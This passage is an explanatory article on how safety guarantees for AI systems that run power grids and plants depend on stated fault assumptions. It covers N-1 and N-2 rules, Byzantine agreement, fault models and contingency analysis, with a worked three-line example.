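# Fault assumptions in safety guarantees for AI-operated grids and plants

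## What a safety guarantee for an AI operator assumes

A safety guarantee for an AI system that runs a power grid or an industrial plant is a claim that the grid or plant will stay within safe limits while the AI is in charge. Every such guarantee rests on a fault assumption, a statement of what may go wrong, where, in what way, how many things at once, how often and how independently. The proof of the guarantee covers only the faults in that statement. Suppose engineers prove that a city keeps its supply whenever any one of its power lines fails. If a storm then brings down two lines together and the city loses power, the proof is still correct, but the assumption that lines fail one at a time was wrong.

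For a conventional grid, the fault assumption is largely a list of equipment that can fail, such as lines, transformers and generators. An AI operator makes the list longer, because the AI, the data it uses and the checks around it can also be wrong. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, states that adding AI to the computer systems that run physical equipment "inevitably generates new failure states".

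### Faults, failures and safety cases

A fault is a defect or disturbance in a component, such as a cracked insulator, a bug in a program, or a meter that reads three percent too high. A failure occurs when a component or system stops delivering the service it should. Many faults never cause a failure. The bug may be in code that never runs, and the meter's error may be too small to change any decision.

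Whether an event is a failure or a fault also depends on the system in question. A dead meter has failed, but a guarantee about the whole grid treats the dead meter as a fault to withstand. (Power engineers often use "fault" only for short circuits, which are one kind among many.) Designers try to stop component failures from growing into a failure of the whole system, usually by adding spares, but spares help only to the extent that they fail independently. A flood can disable two backup pumps in the same basement, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

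A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators require one for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. The author starts with a broad claim, such as that an AI controller will not cause a blackout in a certain region, and breaks it into narrower claims until each can be supported by a test, a proof or an operating record. Each piece of evidence depends on an assumption about which faults can occur. A simulation study, for example, supports a claim only for the faults included in the simulation, so even a sound safety case does not show that the system is safe under a fault the author left out.

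### How operators hold a grid together

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. Frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes per second, shows how well the two match. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage. In *Volta programme*, Ahmadi writes that staff at Britain's national control centre balance supply and demand in real time, plan for contingencies and hold the frequency at 50 hertz. North American grids run at 60 hertz.

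Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from place to place and has to be controlled locally. The Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical limit of five percent above or below the nominal value and warns that a generic AI model may recommend actions that break it. Operators control voltage mainly with reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so each area needs its own sources. Capacitor banks supply reactive power, which raises voltage, and reactors absorb it, which lowers voltage. Lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and consume it when heavily loaded, so voltage can sag when one line drops out and its neighbours pick up the load. Voltage can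 also run too high, as it did in the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

A protection relay measures current and voltage at one spot and opens a circuit breaker when the readings point to a short circuit or an overload. It can clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second, with no person involved. It protects the equipment next to it, using no information about the wider grid. When it disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to neighbouring lines, whose relays may then disconnect those as well. This sequence, in which each failure makes the next more likely, is called a cascade.

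Control room operators see the grid through a state estimate, a picture of voltages and flows that a computer calculates from measurements across the network and a model of how the equipment connects. The computer updates the estimate every few minutes or faster. If the model shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the estimate is wrong, and any person or program that relies on it is acting on incorrect voltages and flows.

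Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports how Vikas Singhvi of EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, described the work of control-room operators. They interpret alarms, trends and weather, use forecasts and simulations to make decisions, then switch equipment and tell generators how much to produce, which is called dispatch. They also simulate the loss of equipment before it happens, commonly under a rule known as N-1, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one listed element.

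### What AI does in grids and plants in late 2026

How much a fault in an AI system matters depends on what the system can do without a person. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, write that AI is moving "from advice to action". Their measures of autonomy include commitment authority, which is roughly the power to make a decision take effect, and override structure, which is how people can step in. Most of the AI that grid operators have publicly described has little commitment authority, because it only forecasts or advises.

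Utilities were forecasting demand long before they used machine learning to do it. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, names demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as current uses, and finds that utilities hold back from wider ones because outputs are uneven or impossible to audit. Britain's system operator, NESO, planned a project from January 2025 to February 2026 to give its control room a new predictor of real-time demand. NESO's *Volta* page on the project puts the saving at around £43 million if the tool cuts the forecast error by 50 megawatts (MW), which matches the cost of 50 MW in every hour of a year at £100 per megawatt-hour. The same page describes the predictor as an input to the software that optimises dispatch. A forecast has no authority of its own, but a bad one can still affect the generators through whatever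 uses it, so a fault assumption that leaves out forecasting tools because they "only predict" is incomplete.

Advisory systems also propose what to do. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes decision support that gives operators recommendations in real time. China Daily (2025) reported that an AI assistant called Qihang helped a dispatcher in Jiaxing, in eastern China, deal with a line that had tripped on 30 July 2025, hours after a typhoon came ashore. Power Technology's *Eletrobras to deploy C3 AI Grid Intelligence across transmission network* reports that the Brazilian utility Eletrobras put a tool that gives operators context on faults into ten substations in 2024 and has since begun to extend it across its transmission network.

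California's grid operator, CAISO, is a larger case. It receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generators out of service, and 200 for transmission equipment. In September 2025 Stewart and colleagues described its AI assistant for reviewing outages as a pilot. The system was in production by the time of a 2026 engineering conference, and each night it now analyses over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, before human reviewers start work. The reviewers keep the final say. Khuhro, whose company built the system, reports these figures from CAISO. They measure the system's speed, but a safety case would depend on how often it overlooks a dangerous combination of outages.

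Britain is working towards using AI in dispatch itself. *UK's NESO partners with Alphabet's Tapestry on Grand Optimiser project* (Latief, 2025) reported the start of that partnership in September 2025. According to NESO's *The Volta programme*, the aim is to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries, and the listed deliverables are designs, a roadmap and an interface mock-up. Conference slides from April 2026 by ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, described the new dispatch system as still to be developed.

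A few systems already issue commands. The clearest example is in Xinchang, a county in Zhejiang province, where the local grid company is piloting a dispatch agent that uses reinforcement learning, a method by which software improves through trial and reward. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 a surge of solar output sent power flowing backwards through the local network. The agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, and the reverse flow ended. In the United States, Stewart and colleagues point to Entergy Louisiana, whose software uses smart-meter data to predict failing transformers and reroutes power automatically. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Both systems work on distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids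 that serve towns and districts, where a wrong command does limited damage. Stewart and colleagues found the industry still cautious about full autonomy.

Small devices can add up to a large capacity, however. China's virtual power plants pool resources such as car batteries and flexible customers so that they behave like one power station. At the end of June 2026, these plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). AI schedules some of the charging and discharging. A program that controls thousands of chargers can pass one mistake to all of them in the same minute, so it is not safe to assume that their failures are independent.

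Generating plants are adopting similar tools. In July 2026 the company that runs a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants on the Yalong River in Sichuan launched an AI platform for forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading. The gains Xinhua reports are in planning. A workflow that took one to two hours now takes about ten minutes, and forecasts of water inflow are around five percent more accurate. For industrial plants in general, CISA and its partners describe predictive models as running close to the machinery, where they spot faulty equipment and sometimes help a local controller hold a known safe state. They describe large language models as used mostly in the business offices, and advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can fabricate plausible but false information. Better models have come out since December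 2025, and fabrication may become less of a concern. The agencies also warn that where AI acts directly on the controls, a problem can escalate before any operator notices it, a risk that depends less on the quality of the model.

There is little safety evidence for AI systems that issue commands. Xie's (2026) review, *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that research still relies on offline accuracy and a limited set of simulated scenarios. An offline test replays recorded data that the AI had no part in producing. Once the AI issues commands, its actions change the grid conditions it must handle next, and a high offline score is little evidence of how well it will handle them.

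### A region on three lines

In a small example, a region draws part of its electricity from the national grid over three identical 100 MW lines and generates the rest itself. An AI controller reads the state estimate, sets the output of the local generators, and switches the capacitor banks and reactors that control voltage. Control room staff can take over, but they don't approve each command. A gate, which is a check outside the AI, approves or rejects each action before it takes effect. Relays protect the lines.

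On a winter evening the region uses 260 MW. Local generators supply 80 MW, and the three lines bring in the other 180 MW, 60 MW each. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 MW each and customers notice nothing. If two fail, the last line has to carry 180 MW but was built for 100, so its relay disconnects it. The region then has 80 MW of generation for 260 MW of demand, and everyone loses power unless automatic equipment cuts off more than two-thirds of that demand within seconds.

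The controller's own decisions affect which faults the region can withstand. Suppose imported power is cheap and the AI turns the local generators down by 40 MW. Each line now carries about 73 MW, well within its limit, and no alarm sounds. But losing one line would put 110 MW on each of the other two. That loss can now start a cascade, even though no equipment has failed and the region could have withstood the same loss an hour earlier.

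Parts of the grid other than lines can also fail. A relay may disconnect a healthy line. A capacitor bank may stay off after the command to switch on. A bad measurement may distort the state estimate, so that the AI lowers generation at the wrong moment and the gate, if it uses the same estimate, lets the command through. No controller could keep the region supplied through every combination of these failures, and each one the company promises to withstand costs money, because lines run half empty or generators burn fuel as a precaution. The company therefore has to decide which failures it will guarantee the region survives, and defend that choice to a regulator.

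## Stating the guarantee as a conditional

A regulator can judge the company's promise for the three-line region only if the promise has a precise form. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, write such promises as conditionals:

*For every run of the system, if the environment meets A and the faults that occur lie in F, then G holds.*

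A run is one complete history of the system from its starting state. A describes the surroundings, for example that the region never uses more than 260 MW. F is the fault model, a precise form of the fault assumption. G is a safety property, which means that a specified bad event never happens, in this case a customer losing supply. A proof covers every run that A and F allow, whereas a simulation of a thousand winter evenings checks only a thousand runs.

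An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If F allows the loss of one line and a storm takes out two, the conditional is true whether or not the region blacks out, so it does not help predict the outcome. For the same reason, even a controller that fails at the first lightning strike can satisfy the conditional if F is empty, so a guarantee can be easy to prove and worthless. Adding faults to F strengthens the guarantee, because a controller that withstands a large set of faults also withstands every smaller set inside it. Two vendors who both advertise "proven safe" operation may be promising very different things, and a buyer has to compare their fault models to find out.

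A proof also covers only a model of the grid. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) expresses the link between model and grid as a formula. If the model satisfies the guarantee, and the assumptions hold for this model paired with this real system in its real surroundings, then the real system satisfies the guarantee too. The paper collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and labels them by subject. About half of the labels concern the choice of model or its accuracy, and less than six percent concern faults. The survey excludes security research, where statements about attacks are more common, but it suggests that authors often leave F unstated.

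Aviation offers some evidence that the danger lies in the unstated part of a guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements, and that the errors were in the requirements themselves. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, whose designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

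### What the fault model has to specify

Hermann Kopetz, a computer scientist who designed fault-tolerant systems for cars and aircraft, called the fault assumption a "fault hypothesis". In *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2004), he described it as "the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system". His version states which units can fail, in what ways and how often, how the system detects a failure, and how long it takes to recover.

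The ways in which a component can fail fall into a few standard classes, shown here for a voltage sensor.

| Class | What the component does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Falls silent and stays silent | The sensor loses its power supply |
| Omitting | Skips some messages | Radio interference blocks one reading in twenty |
| Late | Sends the right value after the deadline | A congested network delays the reading by a minute |
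| Wrong value | Sends an incorrect value on time | The sensor reads three percent too high |
| Arbitrary | Anything at all, including different values to different receivers | The control room receives "normal" while the gate receives "low" |

The arbitrary class includes the other four, so a design that withstands it withstands them all. It is also the hardest to withstand, so designers are tempted to assume that a broken component just stops. Kopetz reports fault-injection experiments that tested this assumption for message timing by deliberately causing faults in working hardware. Without an error detector, components failed silently about fifty times for every time they failed in some other way. A detector beside each component raised the ratio to about a thousand to one, and with an independent central detector the researchers saw only silent failures. Even rare exceptions can matter.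 In one case Kopetz gives, an electronic brake command is sent slightly outside its specified timing or voltage, and the car turns because the two left wheels accept the command and the two right wheels reject it.

A limit on the number of faults needs a time window. Li and colleagues cite a guarantee that holds if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements go missing. Suppose a sensor sends a reading every four seconds and at most two of any ten consecutive readings may be missing. Readings then arrive no more than twelve seconds apart. A limit of 20 percent on the average loss would be weaker, because it would allow an hour without any data if the sensor then sent every reading for the next four hours.

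Duration matters because a brief fault can have a lasting effect. By Kopetz's rough figures for computer chips in 2004, permanent hardware failures occurred less than once in ten million hours, while temporary ones could occur as often as once in a thousand hours. A temporary fault may corrupt a stored value, such as the status of a circuit breaker, and the value stays wrong until the software refreshes it. The fault model therefore has to give the time until the system has recovered and the minimum interval before the next fault.

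The guarantee also has to state which components fail independently. Kopetz divides a system into fault-containment regions, groups of parts that share something a single fault can affect, such as a power supply, a clock or a physical space. The designer assumes that separate regions fail independently and counts each region as a single unit. Kopetz treats a whole chip as one unit, so an error detector on the same chip as the component it watches does not count as independent. By the same reasoning, an AI controller and its gate on one server are one unit, even if different teams wrote their software carefully. Separate regions can also lose their independence when one sends a wrong value that another uses.

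### Leaving the normal states and returning

Once F is fixed, a designer needs a test for whether the system withstands it. *Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993) provides one that researchers still use. The system works as intended in a set of legal states. A larger set, the fault span, contains the legal states and every state that the faults in F can lead to. The test requires closure, which means that neither the faults nor the system's own actions take the system out of the fault span. It also requires convergence, which means that the system returns to the legal states once faults stop.

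Gärtner's *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (1999) illustrates the test with a tiny program that keeps switching a variable between 1 and 2. A fault can set the variable to 0, and a recovery rule then sets it to 1. The legal states are 1 and 2, and the fault span is 0, 1 and 2. If something sets the variable to 3, it stays there because the program has no rule for that value.

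For the three-line region, a legal state is one in which no line is overloaded and none would be after the loss of any one line. With all three lines in service, imports can be at most 200 MW, because the two lines left after a loss must be able to carry them. On the winter evening in the example, the region imports 180 MW, so its state is legal. Losing a line cuts nobody off, but the state is no longer legal, because a second loss would overload the last line. To return to a legal state, the AI must cut imports to 100 MW by raising local generation from 80 MW to 160 MW. If F allows another line to fail before the AI has done this, closure does not hold. The proof therefore depends on the minimum interval between faults.

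Convergence needs a similar condition. In *Detectors and Correctors*, Arora and Kulkarni assume that only finitely many faults occur in a run, because a system may never make progress if faults keep interrupting it. They write that in practice the faults have to stop for long enough.

The same authors distinguish three kinds of tolerance by how the system behaves after a fault. A system masks a fault if it continues to meet its whole specification, as the region does when it loses a line and customers notice nothing. It fails safe if it avoids the bad event but may stop doing useful work, like a boiler controller that shuts off the fuel when it loses its pressure sensor. With nonmasking tolerance, the system may break its specification for a while and then recover, as when a voltage leaves its limits for a few seconds after a line fails and then returns.

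One system can combine these. Gärtner describes the Ariane 5 rocket's ground control system, which masked the failure of any single component and stopped in a safe state after two successive failures. Schneider's *Automated Analysis of Fault-Tolerance* gives a similar requirement as typical: the system must operate normally when one component fails arbitrarily, and safely, though possibly in a degraded way, when another also crashes. Such a guarantee has two fault models, each with its own G.

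A safe stop is harder to define for a grid than for a rocket on its launch pad, because customers keep using power when the controller stops. Suppose the AI halts while the region is importing 180 MW, and local generators hold their last setting. If demand then rises by more than 20 MW, imports exceed 200 MW and the region can no longer withstand the loss of a line, even though nobody has issued a wrong command. A claim that an AI controller "fails safe" should therefore specify how long the resulting condition stays safe, and who or what takes over before that period ends.

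### How many voltage sensors are enough

The type of failure a designer assumes largely determines how many spares the system needs. If sensors fail only by ceasing to send readings, *f* + 1 of them can tolerate *f* failures, because any reading that arrives is correct.

If a sensor can send a wrong value, its reading has to be compared with those of other sensors. Suppose three sensors measure the same voltage. Two read 98.9 and 99.1 percent of the nominal value, and the third is faulty. A voter, a device that collects the readings and passes on the middle one, passes on 99.1 if the faulty sensor reads 120, and 98.9 if it reads 60. Whatever the faulty sensor sends, the result lies within the range of the correct readings. If two of the three sensors were faulty and read 120 and 121, the voter would pass on 120. In general, 2*f* + 1 sensors are enough to mask *f* wrong values, provided the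 voter works and every controller receives its result. The fault model therefore has to exclude the voter from the parts that can fail.

Without a trusted voter, the controllers have to agree among themselves, which is harder. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares this to generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Engineers have since called arbitrary failures Byzantine. The paper requires that all working receivers use the same value and that, if the sender is working, this value is the one it sent.

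Three substations, North, East and South, cannot meet both conditions if one of them may be faulty. North measures the voltage and sends "low" or "normal" to East and South. East and South each control a capacitor bank, and they should switch the banks on together or not at all. They also forward to each other what they received from North.

Suppose South is faulty. North sends "low" to East and South, but South forwards "normal" to East. East must act on "low", because North is working and sent that value. Now suppose instead that North is faulty and sends "low" to East and "normal" to South. South correctly forwards "normal". East has received the same messages as before, so it again acts on "low". By the same argument, South acts on the "normal" it received from North, so two working substations use different values.

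Adding a fourth substation, West, solves the problem. The three receivers forward North's message to one another, and each takes the majority of the three values it then holds, or an agreed default if there is no majority. If North is working and one receiver is faulty, each working receiver holds at least two correct copies. If North is faulty, all three receivers are working, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result.

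Lamport and colleagues proved that, in general, agreement despite *f* arbitrary failures requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants. If 3*f* were enough, three computers could each simulate *f* participants and so tolerate one faulty computer among the three, which is impossible. This limit does not apply if participants sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. East and South could then compare two contradictory messages signed by North and conclude that North is faulty.

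If North's sensor is broken, the procedure only ensures that every working substation uses the same wrong number. The remedy is to put a sensor at each of the four substations. Each substation in turn distributes its reading by this procedure, so all working substations end up with the same four values. They then all use the same rule to choose a middle value.

These results also assume that messages between working participants arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that it can detect a missing message, which requires a maximum delivery time and roughly synchronised clocks. In the version without signatures, a broken communication link counts as one of the *f* failures. The number of participants and messages also grows quickly. Withstanding two faulty participants takes seven in all, and the last round of forwarding alone takes 120 messages. Lamport and colleagues accept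 that designers can save money by assuming that a computer may fail to respond but never responds incorrectly, though not where a system needs extremely high reliability. Choosing the class of fault to assume for an AI controller is a separate decision.

### Dividing the guarantee among components

A proof about a whole grid is usually too large to do in one piece, so engineers write an assume-guarantee contract for each component. Each contract is a smaller conditional: if the component's inputs meet its assumptions, its outputs meet its guarantee. The contracts can be combined when one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption.

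In the three-line region, the state estimator's contract could be that if at most one measurement is wrong, its estimate of total imports is within 3 MW of the true value. The gate approves a command only if estimated imports stay at or below 195 MW, so its contract could be that if the estimate is within 5 MW of the true value, no approved command takes real imports above 200 MW. An error of at most 3 MW meets the gate's 5 MW condition, so the two contracts together guarantee that with at most one wrong measurement, the gate never approves a command that takes real imports above 200 MW.

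If two measurements are wrong, the estimator's contract allows any output. The gate's assumption may then be false, and the gate could approve a dangerous command without breaking its contract. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses this property to find the source of a failure. When a component's assumption is false, engineers look for the other component whose guarantee should have made it true. The method cannot find two faults that cancel each other out, or show whether a component that received bad inputs was also faulty.

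Some assumptions remain that no component can satisfy. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It works only if body heat shows through the workers' clothing, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. Such assumptions belong in A or F of the overall guarantee, where the operator can see them and take responsibility for them.

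### Searching for the faults that break the guarantee

Engineers can also start from the failure they want to avoid and search for the faults that cause it. A model checker is a program that explores the states a model can reach and looks for one that violates G. To include faults, the engineer extends the model. For a component that may crash, Gärtner adds a variable that is true while the component is up, adds an action that can make the variable false at any moment, and allows the component's normal actions only while the variable is true. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) describes xSAP, a tool that adds such faults automatically from a library.

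The checker then looks for minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of faults that can cause the unwanted event, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it can do so. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) explains that the software finds these sets by searching for the smallest assignments of the fault variables that violate the requirement.

When the region imports 180 MW, and the model assumes that only lines can fail and nobody has time to readjust, the checker would return three minimal cut sets, one for each pair of lines. After the AI lowers local generation by 40 MW, the checker would return three sets with a single line in each, and the region no longer meets N-1. If the model at 180 MW also included a bad measurement large enough to cause the AI to lower generation and the gate to approve the change, the checker would return additional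 pairs, each consisting of the bad measurement and one line.

That last result would be missing if the engineer had modelled the lines but not the measurements. A model checker searches combinations of the listed faults far more thoroughly than a person could, but it cannot add a fault to the list. If the engineer supplies a probability for each fault, the tool can also calculate the probability of the blackout, though multiplying the fault probabilities is correct only if the faults are independent.

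### N-1 written out in full

For the three-line region, the one-sentence rule known as N-1 becomes a longer conditional:

- **Starting state:** no line is overloaded, and the loss of any one line would not overload another.
- **A:** demand stays at or below 260 MW, and the national grid can supply whatever the region imports.
- **F:** one line at a time may disconnect and stay out. Another may follow only after the region has returned to a secure state. Everything else works, including relays, measurements, capacitor banks, local generators, the AI and the gate.
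- **G:** no line stays overloaded, voltage stays within its limits and no customer loses supply.

The one-sentence rule leaves out the starting state. Li and colleagues found that many published safety guarantees likewise hold only from declared starting states, and warn that users may take them to hold everywhere. In the region, the AI's actions determine whether the starting state is secure. When it raises imports to 220 MW, the conditional remains true but no longer applies. The company therefore also needs a guarantee that the AI and the gate together keep the region secure before anything fails. That guarantee depends on correct measurements.

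The clause about relays is just as important. When lightning strikes a line, its relays must disconnect that line quickly and leave the others connected. If a breaker fails to open, backup relays farther away have to clear the short circuit and may disconnect healthy equipment too. One lightning strike can then remove two lines, which is outside F. Voltage also depends on working equipment. The reactive power that a line consumes under load rises roughly with the square of the current, so two lines carrying 90 MW each consume about 50% more than three lines carrying 60 MW each. If the capacitor banks do not supply the difference, voltage can fall too low even though no line is overloaded.

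Finally, N-1 assumes time to readjust. Between the loss of a line and the return to a secure state, the guarantee does not cover another loss, and the control room should know that. *The Timed Asynchronous Distributed System Model* (Cristian and Fetzer, 1999) describes a way to provide such a warning in computer networks. A service meets its specification while failures stay below a stated rate, and when it no longer can, the programs that depend on it can detect the change in time. A grid controller could similarly raise an alarm when its guarantee lapses. Returning the region to a secure state requires 80 MW of extra local generation, which takes twenty minutes if the generators can add 4 MW a minute. If they have only 50 MW in reserve, the operators must either cut off 30 MW of demand or accept the risk of a second loss until the line is back in service.

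## Choosing which equipment failures to withstand: N-1, N-2 and the single-failure criterion

The N-1 guarantee for the three-line region covers the failure of one line at a time. The company could promise, for example, that the region survives the loss of any two lines, but it would then have to import less power and run its own generators harder. Grid operators and plant designers have faced this choice for decades, and most now follow written rules that list the failures a system must withstand. An AI controller that takes over dispatch has to follow the same rules, and operators check compliance with a routine calculation.

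### How operators check a contingency

Contingency analysis simulates each listed loss before it happens. The software starts from the state estimate and removes one element from the model, along with everything else that would disconnect at the same time. NERC sets reliability rules for North American grids, and its standard *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* requires planners to remove every element that protection and other automatic controls would disconnect. For example, if a line and a transformer share a breaker, a short circuit on the line disconnects both.

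The software then solves the power flow, which means finding the voltages and flows at which the power entering each point of the network equals the power leaving it. Operators cannot simply choose how power divides among parallel lines. In a common approximation, the flow on a line is

*flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x*

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends, which measure how far the voltage at each end is ahead in its cycle, and *x* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The region's three lines have the same ends and the same reactance, so they carry 60 MW each. When one fails, the angle difference grows by half and the other two carry 90 MW each. If one of those two had half the reactance of the other, they would carry 120 MW and 60 MW. The first would exceed its limit, although the two lines together can carry 200 MW. Adding up capacities is therefore no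 substitute for the calculation.

The full equations include voltage and reactive power, and the software solves them by successive approximation. Sometimes it finds no solution, which can mean that voltage would collapse after the loss or only that the data are poor. The European Union's guideline on electricity transmission system operation, a binding 2017 regulation, requires real-time data accurate enough for these calculations to reach a solution.

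The next step is to compare the results with the limits. BOE's *Criterios de funcionamiento y seguridad para la operación del sistema eléctrico* (2016), the Spanish operating procedure known as P.O. 1.1, requires voltages on the 400-kilovolt network to settle between 380 and 435 kilovolts after a single loss, and allows a line to exceed its thermal limit by up to 15 percent for less than twenty minutes. The temporary overload is worth money because it would let the three-line region import 230 MW instead of 200. After a loss, each remaining line would carry 115 MW, and the AI would have to raise local generation by 30 MW within twenty minutes, which would take seven and a half minutes at 4 MW a minute.

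If a simulation shows that losing a piece of equipment would break a limit, the operator can change the dispatch immediately or prepare a remedial action to use only if the loss occurs. Preparing an action is usually cheaper, because nothing changes unless the equipment fails. The EU guideline takes available remedial actions into account when it defines a grid's normal state, so a grid can count as secure even if it would need a remedial action after a loss to stay within limits. If an AI controller must carry out that action, the guarantee also assumes that the AI will be working in the minutes after the loss.

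The software repeats these steps for every entry on the list and starts again when a new state estimate arrives. Operators also run the analysis on forecasts so they can change a plan before the day begins.

The power flow shows where the grid settles after a loss, but not how it swings in the first seconds. P.O. 1.1 provides for a separate study of this stability when conditions call for one. The study places a severe short circuit at the worst point on a line and assumes that the protection works correctly. A result of "N-1 secure" holds only for the limits that the software checked. The ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) reports that regional coordinators had judged the country's grid N-1 secure for power flows before its blackout, although the same analysis predicted excessive voltage at every 400-kilovolt node.

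### Why operators do not check every combination

A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 single losses to simulate, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. If one power flow takes a thousandth of a second, the single losses take ten seconds, the pairs fourteen hours and the triples more than five years. A thousand processors would finish the pairs in under a minute, but the triples would still take almost two days, and the state estimate goes out of date within minutes.

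The other obstacle is that some pairs of failures have no remedy, however much computing power is available. P.O. 1.1 notes that only two lines feed certain points on the Spanish network. Losing both cuts those points off from the transmission network however the operator dispatches the generators, so the operator could not meet a rule covering every pair until each point had a third line. The procedure instead tells the operator to act urgently when one of the two lines fails, to limit the effects of a second failure, and to schedule maintenance for when a second failure would matter least.

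### What a stronger assumption costs

With all three lines in service, the region can import 300 MW with no allowance for failures, 200 MW if it must withstand the loss of any one line (N-1), and 100 MW if it must withstand the loss of any two at once (N-2). In general, *n* identical lines of capacity *c* can carry (*n* − *k*) × *c* if the region must withstand the loss of any *k* lines. For the same total capacity, each additional failure reduces the import limit by less when there are more lines. Ten lines of 30 MW also total 300 MW, but could carry 270 MW under N-1 and 240 MW under N-2.

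On the winter evening, the region imports 180 MW. To meet N-2, it would have to cut imports to 100 MW and generate the other 80 MW itself. If local power costs €50 more per megawatt-hour than imported power, meeting N-2 costs an extra €4,000 an hour, whether or not a line fails.

N-1-1 is a cheaper intermediate choice because it allows time to readjust between the two losses. The region can still import 180 MW if it pays to keep 80 MW of local generation ready, and it burns the extra fuel only when a line is out.

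These costs become large on a national grid. Spain's grid company, Redeia, uses reinforced operation to prevent blackouts. El Español's *Las eléctricas rechazan el tope al gas* (2026) reported that the extra cost had passed €1 billion. The electricity companies argue that reinforced operation has no legal basis.

### N-1 counts events on a list

The name N-1 suggests that one piece of equipment breaks. The EU guideline defines the rule differently: after a contingency, the elements still in operation must be able to cope without breaking a limit. One contingency can remove several elements. The guideline divides contingencies into three classes:

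- **Ordinary:** the loss of a single branch, such as a line, or a single injection, such as a generator.
- **Exceptional:** several losses at once with a common cause, such as a storm that brings down a tower carrying two lines.
- **Out-of-range:** several losses at once without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the reference incident, the largest sudden imbalance that the grid's fastest reserves must cover. For continental Europe this is 3,000 MW, as scatalan, in *2025-April-28*, notes.

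Each operator's list must include the ordinary contingencies. The operator must also add an exceptional contingency if it would have a high impact, or when weather or operating conditions make it significantly more likely.

Suppose two of the region's three lines hang on the same towers. The import limit is 200 MW if the operator's list of failures leaves out the loss of both lines, and 100 MW if the list includes it. The operator can describe the grid as N-1 secure in either case. The limit can also change during the day. If the operator adds the double loss to the list when a storm approaches, a controller still using the morning's list will import too much.

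The guideline also exempts an operator from N-1 while it switches equipment or prepares and carries out remedial actions. Unless the member state decides otherwise, the operator is also exempt where there are only local consequences within its own control area. A blackout confined to the three-line region could fall under that exemption, so a promise to follow the guideline may not guarantee that the region stays supplied.

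Spain's P.O. 1.1 is more specific about which double losses count. The operator must consider the loss of both circuits of a double-circuit line if they share towers for more than 30 kilometres, or more than 50 kilometres for lines built or renovated in 2005 or later. If the region's two lines share 40 kilometres of towers dating from 1990, the operator must consider their joint loss until the owner renovates them.

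The Spanish list also includes the loss of an area's largest generator together with one of the lines connecting the area to the rest of the grid. This applies only in special situations, such as when the replacement is a thermal power station that takes a long time to start. Suppose that one generator in the three-line region supplies 60 of the 80 MW of local power. If it fails together with a line, the other two lines have to carry 120 MW each. The region can withstand the loss of the generator or of any one line, but not the loss of both together.

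P.O. 1.1 requires that no customer lose supply in any of the three classes, but it loosens the technical limits for the double losses. The lowest acceptable voltage on the 400-kilovolt network falls from 380 to 375 kilovolts, and transformers may run up to 20 percent above their rating in winter, instead of 10 percent.

### How NERC grades failures by what they may cause

NERC's planning standard, TPL-001, applies to studies of how the grid should perform in future years, not to minute-by-minute operation. It sorts events into eight categories, P0 to P7. In P1 to P7, customers may lose supply if the failed equipment was their only connection. The categories differ mainly in whether a plan may also rely on cutting off other customers to keep the grid within its limits.

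| Category | Event | May the plan rely on cutting off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing fails | No |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, voltage-control device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with limited exceptions |
| P2 | A line section opens without a short circuit, or a fault occurs in a busbar (a conductor that joins several lines in a substation) or a breaker | No for the line section; mostly only at lower voltages for the others |
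| P3 | Loss of a generator, readjustment, then loss of another element | No, with limited exceptions |
| P4 | A short circuit, and a breaker that sticks when it should open | Mostly only at lower voltages |
| P5 | A short circuit, and the failure of a protection component that has no backup | Only at lower voltages |
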